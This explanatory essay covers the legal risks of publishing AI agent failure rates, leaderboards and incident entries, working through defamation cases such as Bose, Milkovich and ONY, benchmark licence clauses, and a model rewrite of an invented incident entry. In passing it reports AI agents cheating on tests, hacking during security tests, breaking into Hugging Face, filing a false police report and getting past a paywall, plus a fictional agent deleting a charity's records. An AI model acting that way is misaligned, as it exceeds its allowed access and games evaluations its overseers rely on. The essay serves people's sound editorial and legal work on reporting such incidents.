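In May 1970 *Consumer Reports* reviewed the Bose 901 loudspeaker and wrote that the sound of individual instruments "tended to wander about the room". Bose sued the magazine's publisher, Consumers Union. After a 19-day trial, the judge decided that the sentence was false, because the engineer who ran the test had heard the sound move only along the wall between the two speakers. A second judge calculated that Bose had lost 824 sales because of the sentence, at a profit of $129 each, for a total of $106,296.

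In *Bose v. Consumers Union* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld an appeals court ruling against Bose. The engineer had described the sound wrongly, and the trial judge didn't believe his testimony that his words were accurate. But defending the description at trial didn't prove that he knew it was wrong when he wrote it. The trial judge had already rejected Bose's separate complaint that its speaker deserved a better rating for sound quality, because sound quality is a matter of opinion.

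Suppose a bug in a scoring script counts every cheating run twice, so that an agent's published cheating rate is 8% when it should be 4%. The published rate is a false statement of fact, but under the rule in *Bose* the publisher isn't liable if it honestly believed the figure. If the developer then sends in logs that reveal the bug and the publisher leaves the 8% up without checking, the publisher will find it much harder to claim that it had no serious doubts.

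The Supreme Court didn't decide whether product reviews always get this much protection, because Bose hadn't contested the point on appeal. A federal appeals court later avoided the same question in *Suzuki v. Consumers Union*, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press.

The Suzuki case also shows how test design can create legal risk. In 1988 Consumers Union rated the Suzuki Samurai "not acceptable" because it could tip over in a sharp turn. The car had completed earlier runs without tipping, after which the testers changed the course. The appeals court decided that a jury could see this as evidence of a rigged test and allowed the case to go to trial, but the two sides settled in 2004 and Consumers Union paid nothing. Someone testing AI agents could face the same accusation if they keep rewriting a scenario until one company's agent cheats. They can reduce that risk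 by running the final version on every agent and reporting how many versions came before it.

### Opinions that imply facts

*Milkovich* began with a brawl at a high school wrestling match in Ohio in 1974. A newspaper columnist wrote that anyone who had been at the match knew the coach, Michael Milkovich, had lied under oath at a hearing about the brawl. An Ohio court rejected his claim because it considered the column, which ran on the sports page, to be opinion.

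The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed. A reasonable reader could take the column as an accusation of perjury, and a court could check that accusation by comparing the coach's statements on different occasions. Putting "In my opinion" in front of "Jones is a liar" doesn't help, because the speaker still implies that he knows facts that make Jones a liar. Stating those facts may not help either if they are wrong or incomplete.

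A publisher who writes "we think the company covered this up" needs evidence of a cover-up. Linking to a timeline that shows a long silence isn't enough, particularly if the timeline leaves out a report the company made to a regulator during that period.

The law still protects statements that nobody could prove false, and exaggeration that no reasonable reader would take literally. In an earlier case, a local paper reported that people called a property developer's negotiating position "blackmail". The Supreme Court held that even a careless reader would have understood this as strong criticism, not a report of a crime.

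The word "felony" on Felony Bench is probably protected for the same reason. The site's slogan is "Be AI, Do Crime", and a note under the chart tells readers to decide for themselves whether a higher score is better. Each entry also describes what the agent did and links to a source.

Taken literally, the word would be very hard to defend. None of the site's sources is a court judgment. The main US hacking law covers people who access a computer knowingly or intentionally, according to the legal news site Above the Law, and it isn't clear whose knowledge would count when an agent acts without instructions. The agent's own understanding is also uncertain. The UK's AI Security Institute found several of the incidents on the list, and Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the institute's researchers weren't yet sure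 when the agent realised it was acting in the real world.

The site also says that its scores "indicate count of illegal activity", which sounds much less like a joke. The joke is even less obvious when other people repeat the numbers. MENA Startup Digest's *AI Models Linked to 17 Autonomous Hacking Incidents During Security Tests* calls the site satirical but reports its total as an ordinary count of cases. A consultant who put "OpenAI: 8 felonies" in a report to clients couldn't assume they would know where the phrase came from. Replacing "felonies" with "unauthorised actions" would tell readers just as much with less risk.

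In *Milkovich*, the Supreme Court left open whether all of these protections cover publishers outside the media, such as a hobbyist with a website. Lower courts have since tended to treat media and non-media publishers alike.

### Safety ratings and letter grades

ARGUS, a company that rates charter airlines for safety, gave a Minnesota airline called Aviation Charter its lowest rating, "Does Not Qualify", in 2001. The next year Senator Paul Wellstone and seven other people died when one of the airline's planes crashed. A newspaper then reported the rating, and the airline sued ARGUS.

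ARGUS worked from government records of accidents and rule violations. Its analysts scored each event from 1 to 10, gave more weight to the past 36 months, and compared the total with those of similar-sized airlines. In *Aviation Charter, Inc. v. Aviation Research Group/US*, Judge Wollman (2005) accepted that anyone could check the underlying records. But ARGUS had used its own judgement to choose and weigh them and defined "safety" by its own method, so a court couldn't call the rating true or false.

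ARGUS did get one fact wrong. It apparently told the newspaper that the airline had drawn 15 "enforcement actions", when most were administrative actions, a milder category. The defamation claim still failed, partly because the newspaper's next sentence explained that most were minor or administrative and that none had led to a fine. ARGUS was lucky that this explanation came right after the error. People often share an incident title or a table row without the sentence that follows it, so a qualification that changes a title's meaning belongs in the title.

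The AI Safety Index's letter grades are much like this rating, because experts read public evidence and decide what it is worth. A developer would find it hard to prove that it deserved a C when the experts gave it a D. It would have a better case against a factual error beside the grade, such as a statement that it has no policy on a risk when the policy is on its website. If the publisher adds up the scores wrongly and gives a company a C instead of a C+, that is also a factual error.

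Other publishers of ratings and warnings have also won. ARG/US withdrew another airline's top rating after a crash killed eight people in 2008. AIN's *ARG/US Prevails in Charter Safety Rating Challenge* (2008) notes that ARG/US did this after any accident. A publisher that follows a standing rule is harder to accuse of singling out one company. In 2011 the Better Business Bureau in St. Louis published a warning to consumers about a charity. Judge Loken (2016) ruled for the bureau in *Others First, Inc. v. Better Business Bureau of Greater St. Louis, Inc*. According to the law firm Lewis Rice, the court treated the warning as opinion based on facts that the bureau had disclosed and shown to be true. But the final ruling came almost five years after the warning.

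The airline in the Wellstone case also accused ARGUS of false advertising under the federal Lanham Act. That claim failed because the two companies weren't competitors. This defence is weaker now because the Supreme Court held in *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2014) that a company can sue for false advertising without being a direct competitor. The change matters most to AI developers that cite a rival's failure rate in their advertising, and to security companies that use a ranking to sell their own services.

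### Scientific conclusions and failure rates

A failure rate looks more like a fact than a letter grade does, because it is based on a count. The closest precedent concerns medical research. ONY and Chiesi sell rival treatments that help premature babies breathe. In 2011 a journal article on a study funded by Chiesi reported that babies who received ONY's product were 49.6% more likely to die than those who received Chiesi's. ONY argued that the article left out figures on how long the babies stayed in hospital, which would have shown that the two groups differed before treatment.

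The court dismissed ONY's claims without a trial. Judge Lynch (2013), in *ONY, Inc. v. Cornerstone Therapeutics, Inc.*, wrote that scientific conclusions can in principle be true or false but are more like opinions while experts disagree about them. Authors aren't liable for a disputed conclusion if their data are genuine and they describe the data and methods accurately, because other experts can then judge the conclusion. He added that a legal claim is weakest when the authors have disclosed the study's flaws and their own conflicts of interest, as these authors had. Chiesi could also hand out extracts from the article, as long as they didn't misrepresent it.

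A leaderboard contains several kinds of statement. "The judge marked 5 of 125 runs as cheating" is a fact, and the tester can keep the logs to prove it. "This agent cheats in about 4% of runs" is a conclusion from those runs, which is the kind of statement the *ONY* decision protects best. "This developer doesn't care about honesty" is a claim about the people at the company, and a test of its agent can't support it.

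Private scenarios like Gray Swan's make the *ONY* defence harder to use, because readers can't judge the conclusion for themselves. Independent review of the scenarios and disclosure of conflicts of interest would therefore also strengthen a tester's legal position. A tester who knows that most of an AI judge's flags are false but still reports each one as cheating could look reckless.

The *ONY* article appeared in a specialist journal, and the law professor Rebecca Tushnet (2013) pointed out that the ruling might apply only to claims made to specialists. AI leaderboards, by contrast, reach most of their audience through the news. The Digital Media Law Project, in *Distinguishing Fact from Opinion*, complained that the court had also blurred the line between fact and opinion by considering the merits of the research. If protection depends on how good a study is, publishers can't be sure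 in advance that they are protected.

### England's Defamation Act

English law is harder on publishers in that they have to prove a damaging statement is true, whereas in the American cases the company generally has to prove it is false.

The Defamation Act 2013 offsets some of this. A company that trades for profit can sue only if the statement has caused, or is likely to cause, serious financial loss. Courts want evidence of that loss and won't assume it from the words alone. A large AI developer with fast-growing revenue could struggle to show that one incident entry had caused such a loss, while a start-up that lost its main customer the day after the entry appeared would find it much easier.

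The Act also offers several defences. One covers honest opinion, if the publisher indicates what the opinion is based on and an honest person could have held it on the facts that existed at the time. Another covers statements on matters of public interest, if the publisher reasonably believed that publishing them was in the public interest. Courts consider what the publisher did to check the story, so asking the company for its side before publishing helps this defence.

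A third defence protects statements in scientific and academic journals if the editor and at least one other expert independently reviewed them. It also covers fair and accurate summaries of such articles, but it fails if the author acted with malice. The defence doesn't cover company websites or preprints (papers that haven't yet been peer reviewed), where many AI results first appear. A tester who expects a defamation claim in England therefore has a good reason to publish the method and main results in a journal first.

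If the publisher lives outside the United Kingdom, an English court will hear a defamation case only if England is clearly the most appropriate place for it. American courts won't enforce a foreign libel judgment that protects speech less than American law would.

### Suits meant to silence critics

Some companies sue critics mainly to exhaust them. Most US states have laws against these suits, known as SLAPPs (strategic lawsuits against public participation). In California, a defendant can ask the judge early on to strike a claim about speech on a public issue. The company must then show a realistic chance of winning, and it usually pays the defendant's legal costs if it can't. Gathering evidence, often the most expensive stage, generally stops while the judge decides.

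These laws have gaps. There is no federal version, some federal courts won't apply the state ones, and California's law excludes certain statements that a business makes about a competitor's products to sell its own. A nonprofit that runs a database would therefore be safer than a security company that uses its ranking in sales pitches. The European Union's 2024 directive lets judges dismiss clearly unfounded claims early, but only in cases with a cross-border element. The United Kingdom's 2023 law covers only speech about economic crime, which would exclude most agent failures.

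A company can also sue critics without claiming defamation. In 2023 the social media company X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had published research about hate speech on the site. X mainly claimed that the group had broken the site's terms of service by collecting posts automatically. A judge in California dismissed the case in 2024 and wrote that X was trying to punish the group for its speech. X appealed.

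### Contracts that restrict publication

A contract can make it risky to publish a true result. In 1983 David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, published tests in which Oracle's database software did badly. Oracle later added a licence clause that forbids customers to publish benchmark results without its permission. Other database companies copied it, and people still call it a "DeWitt clause".

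Such clauses aren't always enforceable. In 2003 a New York court barred the maker of McAfee antivirus software from telling customers that they couldn't publish reviews or test results without its consent. A 2016 federal law voids terms in standard contracts that stop individuals from publishing reviews and performance assessments, but it protects individual customers more clearly than professional testing companies.

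A contract dispute can also expose real faults in a test. In February 2017 the security company CrowdStrike sued NSS Labs, a security product tester, to stop it from publishing a critical report. CrowdStrike said that NSS had obtained its software improperly and broken the licence terms. The judge refused to block the report, and NSS published it the next day. The companies settled in 2019, and NSS withdrew its assessment and acknowledged that its testing was incomplete and that it hadn't configured the product properly. An AI developer could raise the same configuration problem if a tester ran its model in a poor harness, so the tester should publish the settings and let the developer check them beforehand.

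Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services, which both sell access to AI models, have long let customers publish benchmarks on two conditions. The customer must release everything others need to repeat the test, and must let the cloud company test the customer's own products and publish the results. A tester who keeps scenarios private may unknowingly break the first condition.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using a model's output to build competing models. An ordinary leaderboard doesn't do that, but a tester who trains an AI judge on the models' answers might have to ask permission. Rules against hacking or bypassing safeguards are a more immediate problem, since some tests consist of that. The developer can close the tester's account, which costs it much less than a lawsuit. Since 2024, researchers have asked AI companies to promise not to punish good-faith safety testing.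 Terms change often, so a tester should save a copy of the terms in force on the day of the test.

### A government database with a right of reply

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission runs SaferProducts.gov, where members of the public can report products that have hurt someone or might do so. Its rules are a useful model for incident databases:

1. The commission sends the report to the manufacturer, within five working days if possible.
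2. The manufacturer can comment, ask the commission to leave out confidential information, or argue that the report is materially inaccurate.
3. The commission normally publishes the report, along with any comment the company wants to make public, ten working days after sending it to the company. A claim of inaccuracy can add another five days.
4. The database warns readers that the commission doesn't guarantee the reports are accurate.

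In 2011, a manufacturer sued to keep a report linking its product to a baby's death out of the Consumer Product Safety Commission's public database. The judge let it sue as "Company Doe" and sealed much of the case, then ruled in 2012 that the report was misleading and barred the commission from publishing it. Public Citizen and two other consumer groups appealed the secrecy. In *Company Doe v. Public Citizen* (2014), a federal appeals court held that a company's worry about its reputation didn't justify hiding its name or the court records.

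The company kept the report out of the database, so a right of reply before publication can stop a wrong report from being published. But the company ended up in a public court case about the same accusation. AI incident databases could copy the ten-day notice for accusations from third parties, and skip it when the source is the company's own disclosure or when users are in immediate danger.

### Disputes in 2025 and 2026

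As of early December 2026, no AI developer appears to have sued anyone for defamation over a failure rating or an incident entry. Developers may see little to gain from suing, since a lawsuit would draw attention to the failure and let the defendant request their internal records.

Critics can also face legal costs without being accused of libel. In 2025, during its lawsuit with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised it, including The Midas Project, which tracks whether AI companies keep their promises. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was backing the nonprofits. A small group that receives a subpoena has to pay a lawyer to answer it.

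So far, the lawsuits over agent failures have been against AI companies rather than publishers. In November 2026, Public Citizen and three other groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies under California's unfair competition law. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites press reports of agents that broke into Hugging Face, sent a false report to Philadelphia's police and got past a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts. If plaintiffs keep using published incidents as evidence, companies will have more reason to dispute the wording of each record.

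A December 2026 entry in Axis Intelligence's tracker of AI incidents could have caused legal trouble. Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #22* (2026) reports that the entry named generative AI as the system involved in a case where Nebraska's Supreme Court had found two invented citations in a lawyer's brief. The lawyer admitted that the cited cases didn't exist but said she hadn't used generative AI to write that part, and the court didn't decide where the citations came from. The tracker's own rules exclude judgments that leave this question open.

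The entry accurately reported the lawyer's denial, which helps. But if AI wrote the passage, what she told the court was untrue, so the label comes uncomfortably close to the accusation in *Milkovich*. An editor who checked only that the source was real and the quotation exact would have missed this problem.

AI-written entries bring another risk. In July 2026 Google failed to get a lawsuit by the activist Robby Starbuck dismissed over false statements its AI made about him, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). The ruling only lets the case continue, but a database that publishes AI summaries under its own name shouldn't assume it can blame the model for false statements in them.

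### Rewriting a risky entry

Here is an invented entry about a bookkeeping agent called Tally, from an invented company called Larkfield:

> **Larkfield's rogue AI commits fraud and destroys charity's records**
>
> Larkfield's agent Tally stole a password from Fernhill Trust and wiped three years of donor records. Larkfield knew Tally was dangerous and covered it up.

A safer version might look like this:

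> **Tally agent reportedly deleted a charity's donor records; most recovered**
>
> Fernhill Trust said on 5 March 2026 that Tally, a bookkeeping agent, had deleted three years of donor records two days earlier. It said on 9 March that it had recovered most of them from a backup.
>
> *Harness builder:* Larkfield. *Model developer:* unknown. *Deployer:* Fernhill Trust, which said it had given Tally an administrator password.
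>
> *Company response:* We sent Larkfield a draft on 13 March. It replied on 20 March that Fernhill's instructions were ambiguous and that Tally now asks for approval before deleting records. Fernhill disputes that its instructions were ambiguous.
>
> *Sources:* Fernhill's statements of 5 and 9 March; Larkfield's letter of 20 March. *Method:* our rules for including and classifying incidents.
>
> *Published:* 30 March 2026. *Corrected:* 2 April 2026. We first reported that Fernhill lost 14,000 records. The correct number is 1,400.

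"Fraud" and "stole" accuse someone of a crime, and nothing in the sources suggests one. The sentence about a cover-up implies that the writer has seen evidence of what Larkfield knew. If the publisher had that evidence, such as an internal warning from February, it should describe the document and let readers draw the conclusion.

"Reportedly" shows readers that the deletion rests on Fernhill's word. Courts can still hold someone who repeats a false accusation responsible along with the person who made it. The word should also qualify the part of the claim that needs it. A title on the AI Incident Database's *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* page says that a former police officer "reportedly" used a particular company's licence-plate readers to track a woman. The caution makes sense because the news headline below it says he pleaded guilty to illegally accessing police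 databases but doesn't mention that company's system.

Putting a date on a correction helps people who copied the old number and gives the publisher a reason to look for other places where it appears. In August 2026, Felony Bench's page listed OpenAI's score as 8, while the description attached to the page's preview image still listed it as 7.

The new version is duller, and fewer people will share it. But engineers can learn from it that a bookkeeping agent had an administrator's password, a fact the first version left out.
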